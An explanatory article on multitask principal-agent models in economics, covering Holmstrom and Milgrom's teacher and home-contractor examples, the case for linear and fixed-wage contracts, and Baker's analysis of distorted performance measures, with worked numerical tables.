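# Distorted performance measures and incomplete proxies: multitask principal-agent models and their use in AI

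## What is the problem with rewarding a measure instead of the goal?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to do work that the principal cannot fully observe, as when an employer relies on an employee or a client on a lawyer. The principal usually responds by tying the agent's reward to something measurable. But the measure often covers only part of what the principal wants, and the agent shifts effort towards the measured part. Economists have modelled this since about 1990. Since 2020, AI researchers have used a similar model for machines that optimise a proxy, a stand-in objective that omits some of the things its user values.

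*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with an American debate of the time over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their pupils' success. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover, and to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking or improving pupils' speech and writing. These opponents thought a fixed wage would be better than a bonus based on the few things a test can measure.

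Some teachers cheated. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes test answers in 1989 to improve her own rating. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes a much larger case. Investigators concluded that 44 of 56 Atlanta schools had cheated on a 2009 test, and found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting pupils' answers. Holmström nevertheless treats cheating as a smaller part of the debate than problems such as teaching to the test.

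The argument over performance pay for teachers continues. Texas funds extra pay for teachers whom their districts rate highly, and by October 2025 its Teacher Incentive Allotment (2025) included 42,294 of them in 809 districts. The Texas Education Agency (2025) based its standards on classroom observations as well as state test scores, so its measure is broader than the one in the 1991 example. There is also evidence that performance pay can work. *Attracting and Retaining Highly Effective Educators in Hard-to-Staff Schools* (Morgan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied a programme that offered highly effective teachers substantial performance-based pay in a district's lowest-achieving schools. Achievement there rose until it nearly matched the district average. When the programme was reversed at some campuses, effective teachers left at high rates and achievement fell immediately. Much of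 the benefit seems to have come from who was teaching rather than from how a given teacher spent the day. The study's result concerns achievement, so it is little help in judging the opponents' worry about curiosity and creative thinking.

In the school example, the district is the principal and the teacher is the agent. *Effort* is whatever the teacher does that takes time or attention, and it can go into different activities. The *true value* is what the district wants, roughly well-educated pupils, which nobody can write into a contract. The *performance measure* is the observable quantity that determines pay, the test score in this case. A *marginal product* is the change in a quantity caused by a small increase in one kind of effort. Each kind of effort has one marginal product for the measure and another for the true value. For example, an extra hour of drill might add two points to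 a class's average score but very little to its education.

*Surplus* is the true value minus both the agent's cost of effort and the cost of making the agent bear risk. It excludes wages because they only move money between the parties. The *first best* is the outcome that would result if the principal could contract directly on the right efforts.

### The one-task model

The older model gives the agent a single task. The agent chooses an effort e, and the principal sees only

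x = e + ε,

where ε is luck or measurement error, normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². Pay is a linear function of the measure, w = αx + β. Here β is a base salary and α is the *incentive strength*, also called the piece rate: the amount paid per unit of the measure.

The agent dislikes risk. Under the model's assumptions an uncertain income is worth its average minus r/2 times its variance, where r stands for the degree of risk aversion. The variance of pay is α²σ², since the piece rate multiplies the luck along with the effort. Effort costs the agent C(e), and each further unit costs more than the last. To the agent, then, the contract is worth

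β + αe − C(e) − ½rα²σ².

Effort does not affect the last term, so the agent works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, that is, until C′(e) = α.

The principal does not mind risk and receives B(e) − αe − β, where B(e) is the true value that the effort produces. Adding the two sides together gives the surplus,

B(e) − C(e) − ½rα²σ².

The base salary has cancelled out. It decides how the parties share the surplus and has no effect on its size.

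Now raise α slightly. Effort goes up by 1/C″ per unit of α, where C″ is the speed at which the marginal cost of effort climbs; an agent with a small C″ responds strongly to pay. Each extra unit of effort adds B′ to the true value and costs C′, which equals α. The cost of risk, meanwhile, goes up by rασ² per unit of α. At the best α the gain and the loss balance:

(B′ − α)/C″ = rασ²

and rearranging gives

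α = B′/(1 + rC″σ²).

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this formula as their benchmark, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives the version in which a unit of effort is worth one unit of money.

For example, if a unit of effort is worth 1, effort e costs ½e² (so that C″ = 1), and r and σ² are both 1, the formula gives α = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Under this cost function, effort equals the piece rate α, whatever its value.

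| Piece rate α | Effort | True value | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First best | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A piece rate of 1 induces the first-best effort, but the cost of the risk it puts on the agent uses up the entire surplus. The best rate is 1/2, which induces half the first-best effort and yields half the first-best surplus. If σ² is 3 instead of 1, the best rate falls to 1/4. If there is no noise or the agent is risk-neutral, the best rate is 1 and the first best is achievable. Holmström describes the risk-neutral case as a rental, in which the agent in effect pays a fixed fee for the job and keeps everything it produces.

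The straight-line pay rule seems to be assumed for convenience, but the economist James Mirrlees showed that it excludes better contracts. In the set-up above, a principal could pay a flat wage and inflict a severe punishment if the result fell below some very low cutoff. When luck follows a normal distribution, a disastrous result is overwhelming evidence of slacking, so the principal could get arbitrarily close to the first best by lowering the cutoff and making the punishment harsher. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. In 1987, he and Milgrom responded with a model in which the agent acts repeatedly and watches the results come in. For example, a salesperson who has already hit a monthly target, or has no hope of hitting it, will push sales into the next month. Under a constant commission, the next sale always earns the same, so there is nothing to gain by waiting. In their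 repeated version, under some strong assumptions, the best contract is linear in total sales.

### What the one-task model leaves unexplained

In this model, anything the agent does to raise the measure also raises the true value. The only reason to weaken incentives is risk, because the principal has to compensate the agent for uncertain pay. Accurate measures should therefore go with strong incentives. If σ² is 0.1 and the other parameters stay at 1, the best piece rate is about 0.91.

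Holmström says in his lecture that, in practice, most employees are on fixed pay. In *The disappearing annual bonus*, Nezaj found that fewer than 40 per cent of some 12 million workers in US payroll records received a bonus in 2024. HR Grapevine (2026) reports that the share was lowest in education, at 18.6 per cent, and that bonuses made up about 3.5 per cent of total gross pay. Bonuses are an imperfect guide to incentive pay, since commissions and piece rates are incentives too and some bonuses have little to do with performance. But a broader estimate gives a similar result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that nearly two-fifths of US working hours in early 2013 were estimated to be in jobs with some performance-related pay.

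The evidence gives little support to risk as the main explanation for this. If it were, incentives should be weaker where results are noisier. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, collected the studies that had tested this prediction. Of eleven on executives and stock options, three found the predicted pattern, three found the opposite and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers, who farm land in return for part of the crop, found that they keep a larger share where returns are more variable. Firms also franchise more of their outlets in riskier settings, and franchisees have much stronger incentives than salaried managers.

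Prendergast argues that firms delegate more when they are uncertain about what should be done. A construction company that knows Canada well tells its manager there what to do and pays a salary. In Armenia, where headquarters doesn't know which decisions are right, it leaves them to the manager and ties pay to the project's profit. Prendergast accepts that risk matters but argues that it need not dominate. The argument also depends on a good measure of results, which the Armenian project lacks if its manager can doctor the accounts.

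The one-task model can produce a fixed wage when even the first bit of effort is unpleasant, so that C′(0) is above zero. Any incentive strong enough to have an effect then brings a minimum cost of risk, and a principal with little to gain may do better to offer none. But the agent then does no work, so this case doesn't describe salaried teachers well, since they do teach.

### Paying for attention

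Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when an agent has several tasks, incentive pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between drilling basic skills and leading discussions, and only drilling affects the test score. Any bonus based on the score gives the teacher a reason to shift an hour from discussion to drilling. Making the test more accurate does not remove that reason. It also remains if the teacher is indifferent to risk, since Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis does not need risk aversion. Whether the shift is bad depends on how much the discussions were worth, which the one-task model does not include.

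Managers knew about this problem long before economists modelled it. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, is largely a catalogue of cases. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward research. A large insurance company tried to reward accuracy in paying surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained loudly when they were paid too little but mostly kept quiet when they were paid too much. New staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", because overpaying a claim improved the measure even though it cost the company money.

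Another of Kerr's cases comes from Broward County, Florida, where psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. This suggests that the fees may have influenced the findings, but Kerr gives no comparison with a county that paid the same fee either way, and perhaps most people who reach such a hearing really are incapacitated.

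Kerr blamed, among other things, managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards and the fact that some parts of a job are much more visible than others. He also allowed that some rewarders are getting just what they want, whatever they say in public. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) went further and argued that organisations often serve two contradictory goals at once and can have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. This matters when applying the models, because a reward only looks foolish relative to some account of the true value, and an outsider's account may be wrong.

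A related idea, Goodhart's law, began as the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the law's wider use for cases where people optimise a metric until further optimisation is useless or harmful.

Neither Kerr nor Goodhart offered a way to work out how strong a reward on an imperfect measure should be, and the one-task model doesn't provide one either. Gibbons admits, "to my continuing embarrassment", that this model cannot express Kerr's title, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", because its single quantity, output, stands for both A and B. To express the title, a model needs two quantities, the measure and the true value, and more than one kind of effort, so that the agent can raise one quantity without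 the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom used such a model in 1991 to show that the best bonus on an easily measured task can be zero, and George Baker later used one to calculate how far a measure is distorted.

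## Why can it be best to pay nothing for work that is easy to measure?

A bonus for one task can reduce what the principal gets from another. If the other task matters enough and nobody can measure it, this loss can be larger than the gain from the bonus, even when the measured task is valuable and the measure is perfectly accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom start their proof from the one-task model.

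### The model with several tasks

The agent now chooses a list of efforts t = (t₁, …, tₙ), one for each activity. The efforts cost the agent C(t) and give the principal a true value B(t), which the contract cannot mention. The parties can observe only a list of signals,

x = t + ε,

where ε is a list of measurement errors with mean zero that follow a normal distribution. The matrix Σ holds the variances of these errors on its diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. A task that nobody can measure is one whose signal has infinite variance.

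Pay is again linear, but each signal has its own piece rate: w = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ + β. Write α·t for the sum of each rate times its effort, and αᵀΣα for the variance of pay. The contract is then worth α·t + β − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα to the agent and B(t) − α·t − β to the principal. The wages cancel as before, which leaves a surplus of

B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα.

Let Cᵢ be the agent's marginal cost of effort on task i, and let Cᵢⱼ be the rate at which Cᵢ rises with effort on task j. The one-task model has no cross terms such as C₁₂. If C₁₂ is positive, an hour spent on task 2 makes the next hour on task 1 more burdensome, perhaps because the agent is tired or short of time, and the tasks are called *substitutes*. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the tasks are called *complements*.

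The agent raises each kind of effort until αᵢ = Cᵢ. Suppose the principal now changes the rates by a small list of amounts dα. Efforts shift by some dt, and since αᵢ = Cᵢ must continue to hold for every task, dα = [Cᵢⱼ]dt, where [Cᵢⱼ] is the matrix of all the second derivatives of cost. The shift in effort adds (B′ − C′)·dt to the surplus, where B′ lists the marginal products of the true value and C′ lists the marginal costs. Because C′ equals α, this gain is (B′ − α)·dt. Meanwhile the cost of risk rises by rα·Σdα, which is rα·Σ[Cᵢⱼ]dt. At the best rates the gain and the loss balance for every possible dt, and this requires

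B′ − α = r[Cᵢⱼ]Σα,

or

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. The condition holds when the agent puts some effort into every task.

If the measurement errors are independent and all the cross terms are zero, the condition splits into a separate one-task formula for each task, αᵢ = Bᵢ/(1 + rCᵢᵢσᵢ²), and the principal can set each rate without considering the others. If the cross terms are not zero, the best rate for one task also depends on the agent's other tasks and how well the principal can measure them.

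### One measured task and one unmeasured task

In the teacher example, t₁ is effort spent on drilling basic skills and t₂ is effort spent on leading discussions. The test score measures only drilling, so x = t₁ + ε, where ε has variance σ₁². The teacher therefore drills until C₁ = α₁. Discussion earns no pay, so the teacher leads discussions until more of it is no longer worth doing for its own sake, that is, until C₂ = 0.

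Suppose the district raises α₁ just enough to get a little more drill, dt₁. Discussion has to adjust so that C₂ stays at zero. This means C₁₂dt₁ + C₂₂dt₂ = 0, or

dt₂ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂)dt₁.

If the tasks are substitutes, every extra unit of drill displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of discussion. The district gains B₁ from the drill and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ from the missing discussion. The teacher's cost goes up by α₁, because C₁ = α₁ and the small change in discussion costs nothing when C₂ = 0. To get one more unit of drill, the district must raise the piece rate by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, and the cost of risk goes up by rσ₁²α₁ times that amount. Setting the net gain equal to the extra cost of risk gives

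B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ − α₁ = rσ₁²α₁(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

and so

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

As in the one-task model, noise and risk aversion increase the denominator and so lower the rate. The numerator is the value of drill minus the value of the discussion it pushes out. If the two values are equal, the best rate is zero, however accurate the test is.

For a worked example, take the cost function

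C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − (t₁ + t₂).

The last term means that the teacher likes the first stretch of either kind of work and would do some of it for a fixed wage. Here C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = ½, so each unit of drill displaces half a unit of discussion. Suppose the test has no noise and a unit of drill is worth 1 to the district. The teacher's two conditions are t₁ + ½t₂ − 1 = α and t₂ + ½t₁ − 1 = 0, which give t₁ = (2 + 4α)/3 and t₂ = (2 − 2α)/3. The formula for the best rate becomes α = 1 − ½B₂.

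| Piece rate on drill | Drill | Discussion | Surplus if B₂ = 1 | Surplus if B₂ = 2 | Surplus if B₂ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | **3.5** |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | **2.67** | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | **2.17** | 2.5 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best rate is ½ if discussion is worth as much as drill, and zero if it is worth twice as much. The one-task model gives a best rate of 1 in every column, because the test is perfectly accurate and drill is worth 1.

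In the middle column, a bonus rate of 1 triples both drill and the measured result, and raises total effort from 1.33 to 2. The true value stays at 2 because the gain from more drill exactly cancels the loss from less discussion. The higher cost of effort therefore reduces the surplus from 2.67 to 2.

A fixed wage is the best the district can do in this column, but it falls well short of the first best. If the district could contract on both efforts, it would ask for 0.67 units of drill and 2.67 of discussion, for a surplus of 4.67. The fixed wage produces the right amount of drill but only a quarter of the right amount of discussion. More generally, with this cost function and no noise, the best rate always brings drill to its first-best level, so the entire shortfall is in discussion.

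When B₂ is 3, the best rate is negative, so the district would pay the teacher less for better scores. A teacher could exploit such a contract by getting pupils to do badly on purpose. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if the agent can always lower the measure at no cost, negative rates are useless and the best remaining choice is zero. Zero is then the best rate for every B₂ of 2 or more, not just for the B₂ = 2 case in the middle column.

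### When the other task has a poor measure

Often the principal can measure the second task, but badly. For example, the district might survey pupils about their discussions. Holmström describes a salesperson whose sales are easy to count but whose effect on the firm's reputation shows up only in customer feedback, which comes disproportionately from unhappy customers.

This example uses the same cost function, with B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2, a noiseless test and an agent whose risk aversion r is 1. If the measure of discussion has variance s, the general condition gives α₂ = 2/(1 + s) and α₁ = 1/(1 + s).

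| Variance of the discussion measure | Rate on drill | Rate on discussion | Drill | Discussion | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 3.17 |
| No measure at all | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |

The test measures drill perfectly in every row, but the best pay rate for drill falls from 1 to 0 as the measure of discussion gets worse. An employer therefore cannot find the best rate by looking at drill alone.

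Holmström explains this by starting from full pay for the measured task. The agent then does the right amount of that task, so a small cut in the rate loses almost nothing there. But the cut makes the other task relatively more attractive, and the principal was getting too little of that task. Holmström concludes that a principal can encourage work that is hard to measure either by paying for it using whatever poor measure exists or by paying less for the work that competes with it.

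### When paying for one task helps the other

We have assumed so far that drill gets in the way of discussion, but it may help instead. A teacher who has spent the morning drilling fractions knows which pupils are lost and may find it easier to lead a good discussion in the afternoon. C₁₂ is then negative, so the term −B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ is positive and the best rate on drill goes up.

If we change the sign of the cross term in the example, so that C₁₂ = −½, the best rate becomes 1 + ½B₂. With B₂ = 2, the district should pay 2 for each unit of drill, twice what the drill itself is worth, because the bonus on drill also increases discussion. Raising the rate from 0 to 2 increases drill from 2 to 4.67, discussion from 2 to 3.33, and the surplus from 8 to 10.67.

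The general condition for the best rate includes the cross terms of the agent's cost but not those of the principal's benefit. If discussion is more valuable to pupils who have mastered the basics, that complementarity in B affects the best rate only through the values of B₁ and B₂. The teacher's split of effort depends on the teacher's own cost and pay, so a bonus on drill still draws time away from discussion if the two compete for the same hours. Even when the skills reinforce each other in pupils, rewarding one encourages the teacher to work on both only if work on one makes work on the other easier.

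### The home contractor

Contracts for remodelling a house rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include such a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to the buyer's ability to check the rest of the work. Commercial building is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and monitor quality, whereas a homeowner cannot easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

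Their Proposition 1 states that under certain assumptions the best linear contract for the homeowner is a fixed wage, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Let t₁ be attention to finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, perhaps with noise, and t₂ attention to care, which the homeowner cannot measure. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The two kinds of attention are perfect substitutes. The contractor's cost is C(t₁ + t₂), so only the total matters.
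- The contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. Cost is lowest at some total t̄ above zero, where C′(t̄) = 0.
- Care is essential. More of either kind of attention is valuable, but B(t₁, 0) = 0: a job done with no care is worth nothing, however punctual.

With a fixed wage, the contractor supplies the total t̄ and does not mind how to split it between the two activities. The homeowner can therefore ask for the best split, and the contractor has no reason to refuse. The resulting true value, B*, is positive. A fixed wage carries no risk, so the surplus is B* − C(t̄).

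With any bonus for punctuality, α > 0, the contractor spends no time on care, because a minute spent on care takes the same effort as a minute spent on punctuality but earns nothing. The true value is then zero, so the surplus is minus the sum of the contractor's cost of effort and the cost of risk. The cost of effort is lowest when total time is t̄, so the surplus is at most −C(t̄), which is below B* − C(t̄).

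With a negative rate, the contractor ignores punctuality and spends all of t̄ on care. The homeowner could ask for the same division under a fixed wage without putting any risk on the contractor, so the negative rate cannot do better. The fixed wage is therefore best. If the contractor is risk-neutral, the cost of risk is zero and the argument still holds.

In the proposition, even a tiny bonus does great damage because the first assumption, that the tasks are perfect substitutes, is extreme. Suppose the contractor's cost is ½(t₁ + t₂ − 2)² and the job is worth 2√(t₁t₂). Under a fixed wage the contractor gives one unit of attention to each activity, and the surplus is 2. A bonus of 0.01 moves all the attention to punctuality, and the surplus falls to just below zero. In the teacher example with B₂ = 2, where the tasks are imperfect substitutes, the same bonus reduces the surplus by less than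 0.0001. Real jobs presumably lie between the two, so the proposition is a poor guide to how much damage a small bonus does. Still, the teacher example shows that zero can be the best rate without perfect substitution.

The proof also depends on what the contractor does when indifferent. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, and justifies it on the grounds that a small perturbation would make the agent strictly prefer that action. This justification is weak here because the natural perturbation would be a tiny payment for care, which the homeowner cannot measure. If the contractor even slightly dislikes careful work, a fixed wage will not get it either.

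The homeowner can use a bonus again if there is some measure of care, however noisy, but the contractor will do both activities only if both earn the same at the margin. Holmström concludes that the two rates have to be equal, and that both have to be low because a strong incentive based on a poor measure of care would put a lot of risk on the contractor. As the measure of care gets worse, both rates go to zero.

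Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that the clauses may be missing because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void any agreed completion date. The two explanations are compatible, and both fit the comparison with commercial building, since standardised projects probably change less too. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the same pattern in factories, where piece rates are relatively rare and tend to come with close monitoring of quality.

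### Work that the agent does unpaid

In both examples the agent does some useful work for a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom justify this by saying that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only beyond it. Most one-task models assume instead that the agent does nothing without incentive pay. The amount of work the agent does without incentive pay does not affect the best contract when there is only one task, but it can determine the best contract when there are several.

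Suppose the last term of the teacher's cost function is −k(t₁ + t₂), where k is the value to the teacher of the first unit of either kind of work. In the original example, k was 1. As before, B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2 and the test is noiseless. When k = 0, all work is unpleasant and the teacher leads no discussions at any piece rate, so paying for drill displaces nothing. The best rate is then 1, as in the one-task model.

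| Unpaid motivation k | Surplus with a fixed wage | Surplus with a rate of 1 on drill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2 |

The district does best to pay the full value of drill and give up on discussion when k is below about 0.46, and to pay no bonus when k is above it. Intermediate rates are never best in this example because a low rate ends discussion without adding much drill, and once discussion has ended, the district has no reason to pay less than the full value of drill.

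So the case for a fixed wage is strongest when people already care about the unmeasured parts of their job, and it fails when they don't. The opponents of test-based pay in the 1991 debate were implicitly claiming that teachers have a high k. Someone who accepts the same model but thinks that many teachers do little beyond what the district checks should favour the bonus.

If t̄ is zero, a home contractor on a fixed wage does no work, and one paid a bonus for finishing on time does punctual work of no value. If pay can depend only on the finishing date, the homeowner should therefore not hire the contractor.

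For a fixed wage to work well, people must also be motivated to do the hard-to-measure task without a bonus. A teacher who enjoys drilling students but not leading discussions would lead few discussions on a fixed wage. Holmström observes that people may also work hard without bonuses to impress whoever decides on promotions, and that this can bias their effort in the same way a bonus does, because some kinds of performance are more visible than others. A fixed wage does not remove that bias.

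The model treats k as a fixed feature of the agent, so a bonus shifts the teacher's time but doesn't change how much the teacher likes the work. The case against bonuses would be stronger than in these calculations if bonuses also made people enjoy their work less, and weaker if they made good work feel appreciated.

### Does the argument depend on linear pay?

Every contract above pays a constant rate per unit, a restriction that may seem arbitrary. Mirrlees's punishment scheme shows that a nonlinear contract can beat every linear one, so a nonlinear contract might also make it worthwhile to pay a bonus for easily measured work.

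In the two-task examples, the case for paying nothing does not depend on pay being linear. The contract can depend only on the signal, which depends only on drill, t₁. Any contract can therefore directly affect only drill, and the teacher then chooses discussion so that C₂ = 0. An extra unit of drill displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of discussion whatever the shape of the contract, so the numerator of the formula does not depend on linear pay. Linearity matters for the denominator, because a nonlinear scheme may be able to induce the same drill while putting less risk on the teacher. When the measure has no noise or the teacher is risk-neutral, the denominator is 1 and linear pay does as well as any other contract.

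The same reasoning extends Proposition 1 to any contract based on the finishing date. A contractor who gives t₁ to punctuality will give the rest of t̄ to care, or nothing if t₁ exceeds t̄. No such contract can produce more than B* − C(t̄), and the fixed wage produces exactly that. A nonlinear clause could, however, be harmless. If the homeowner pays a flat sum for meeting an undemanding deadline, the contractor will meet it and willingly spend the remaining hours of t̄ on care. The proposition is therefore a somewhat weaker explanation of missing clauses, since it explains why homeowners do not pay by the day for speed but not why they leave out a generous deadline.

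*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) provides the defence of linear pay where noise matters, using a repeated model. In its continuous version, the agent controls how fast the running total of results drifts upwards, but not the frequent small shocks to it. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that getting richer or poorer does not change the agent's attitude to a given gamble. Early luck therefore does not affect the best incentive later. The principal faces the same problem at every moment, so the same solution is best each time, and the payments add up to a linear function of the final total.

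The result also covers several accumulating totals, as the multitask model requires. That model assumes that the agent chooses effort once and for all and that the principal must use linear pay. The 1991 paper describes these as two unrealistic assumptions that exactly offset each other, because the solution is the same as when the agent can adjust effort continuously and the principal can use any contract.

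How much this proves is open to dispute. Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, found that the optimality of linear pay comes from constant risk aversion and a technology that stays the same over time. The popular intuition is that linear pay is best because agents can game anything else, but manipulation plays no part in much of the formal analysis.

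They also distinguish two meanings of "linear". Most of the 1987 results concern pay that is linear in counts of how often each kind of outcome occurred, which need not be linear in profit. For example, the agent might not earn the same for two periods with a profit of 1 each as for one period with 0 and one with 2. For pay to be linear in profit, the principal must be unable to see the counts. In a version with many short periods, Hellwig and Schmidt show that pay linear in profit comes arbitrarily close to the best possible, provided that the principal sees only the final total and the agent can destroy profits unnoticed.

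Sannikov (2008) solved a more general continuous-time model and found that the best contract is only approximately linear, and only over short periods. Holmstrom and Milgrom had written that their model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where profits build up from persistent effort, and admitted that they were stretching it by applying it more widely. Sales commissions fit this description well, but a bonus for a single test at the end of the school year fits less well, and the exact size of the denominator is quite uncertain in that case.

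More recent work defends linear pay differently, by asking which contract does best in the worst case when the principal knows little. Dütting and colleagues survey this literature. Gabriel Carroll (2015) assumed that the principal knows only some of the actions available to the agent, and showed that paying the agent a fixed share of the output then gives the best guarantee. Under such a contract the agent earns more only when the principal does. If the agent keeps a quarter, the principal receives three times what the agent is paid, whatever the agent does. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, note that Carroll's result covers only contracts without randomness, and that a lottery over linear contracts guarantees the principal strictly more. The best lottery still uses only linear contracts.

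A principal who does know the details may earn less by insisting on a linear contract. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which the agent has three possible actions. The best linear contract leaves the principal with 3, while the best contract of any kind pays only for the best outcome and leaves the principal with 3.5. The gap can be much larger. In the worst case, the best contract earns the principal n times as much as the best linear contract, where n is the number of actions.

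Carroll's guarantee does not carry over to the teacher, because it depends on giving the agent a share of the output that the principal actually wants, and nobody can measure that output in the multitask problem. A share of the test score ties the teacher's pay to the score instead. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) comes closer to the multitask case, with several tasks, a signal for each, and a true value that is separate from the signals. The principal knows the average signal that each combination of efforts produces but nothing else about how the signals vary. Under a linear contract the expected payment depends only on those averages, so the agent's choice and the principal's payoff are the same however the signals vary around them. Zuo proves that for every other contract there is a linear one with a worst case at least as good.

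But Zuo assumes that the agent dislikes even the first bit of effort, so a fixed wage gets no work at all. The result therefore supports linear contracts in jobs where k is zero, and the argument for paying nothing for easily measured work does not apply to those jobs.

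## How is the distortion of a measure calculated?

The test in the teacher example measures drill perfectly but doesn't measure discussion. Most measures instead respond to many of the things an agent does, but in the wrong proportions. In 1992 the economist George Baker worked out how strongly a principal should reward such a measure, and in 2002 he expressed its distortion as an angle. His models leave out the unpaid motivation that made a fixed wage work for the homeowner, so the best piece rate is above zero whenever paying for the measure produces any true value.

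### When the agent knows more than the contract

In Baker's 1992 model, the agent signs a contract, then learns something about the circumstances (the *state of the world*) before deciding how hard to work. The principal cannot write these circumstances into the contract. The agent is risk-neutral, so any shortfall from the first best comes from the performance measure, not from risk aversion.

Let Vₑ be the marginal product of effort for the true value, and Pₑ its marginal product for the measure. Both vary from state to state. Effort e costs ½e², and the agent earns α per unit of the measure. One more unit of effort then earns αPₑ and costs e, so the agent chooses e = αPₑ. This effort adds αVₑPₑ to the true value and costs ½α²Pₑ². If E[·] stands for the average over all states, the surplus is

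αE[VₑPₑ] − ½α²E[Pₑ²],

which is largest at

α = E[VₑPₑ]/E[Pₑ²].

For example, suppose a salesperson earns a commission on this quarter's revenue and meets two kinds of customer equally often. Bargain hunters buy a lot at thin margins, so a unit of effort brings in 10 of revenue but is worth only 5 to the firm. New customers buy little at first but come back later, so a unit of effort brings in 5 of revenue and is worth 10. The formula gives a commission of 50/62.5 = 0.8.

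| | Bargain hunters | New customers | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal product for true value | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Marginal product for revenue | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| First-best effort | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Effort at a commission of 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| True value | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of effort | 32 | 8 | 20 |
| Surplus | 8 | 32 | 20 |
| First-best surplus | 12.5 | 50 | 31.25 |

A unit of effort adds 7.5 on average to both revenue and true value, so an employer might set the commission at 1. The salesperson would then work the right amount on average, but would spend 10 units of effort on each bargain hunter and only 5 on each new customer. The surplus would fall to 18.75.

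The surplus falls because the salesperson can tell the two kinds of customer apart. A salesperson who could not would work 7.5 units on each at a commission of 1, for a surplus of 28.1. Knowing the difference reduces the surplus to 20 even at the best commission rate, because the salesperson uses the knowledge to pursue revenue rather than true value. If the measure tracked true value for each kind of customer, the same knowledge would raise the surplus from 28.1 to 31.25.

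### Correlation at the margin

E[VₑPₑ] equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of the marginal products. The best rate therefore depends on whether effort tends to be more valuable in the states where it raises the measure more. In the sales example, the two marginal products move in exactly opposite directions. The table below keeps the values 5 and 10 for each marginal product and changes only how they are paired.

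| Correlation between the marginal products | Best rate | Share of first-best surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 81% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 64% |

Even in the last row, the commission achieves a fairly large share of the first-best surplus, because every sale has some value. With marginal products of 1 and 10 instead of 5 and 10, a correlation of −1 would reduce the best rate to about 0.2 and the share of the first-best surplus to 4 per cent.

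The correlation between the *levels* of the measure and the true value is different, and it can be badly misleading. Suppose a laboratory is considering paying its scientists per patent. In half the weeks, a scientist sees a way to make progress on an important problem that won't lead to a patent. In the other half, the scientist sees a trivial variation on an existing product that is worthless but patentable. The field as a whole also has good and bad years, and a good year brings both more patents and more valuable discoveries, whatever the scientist does.

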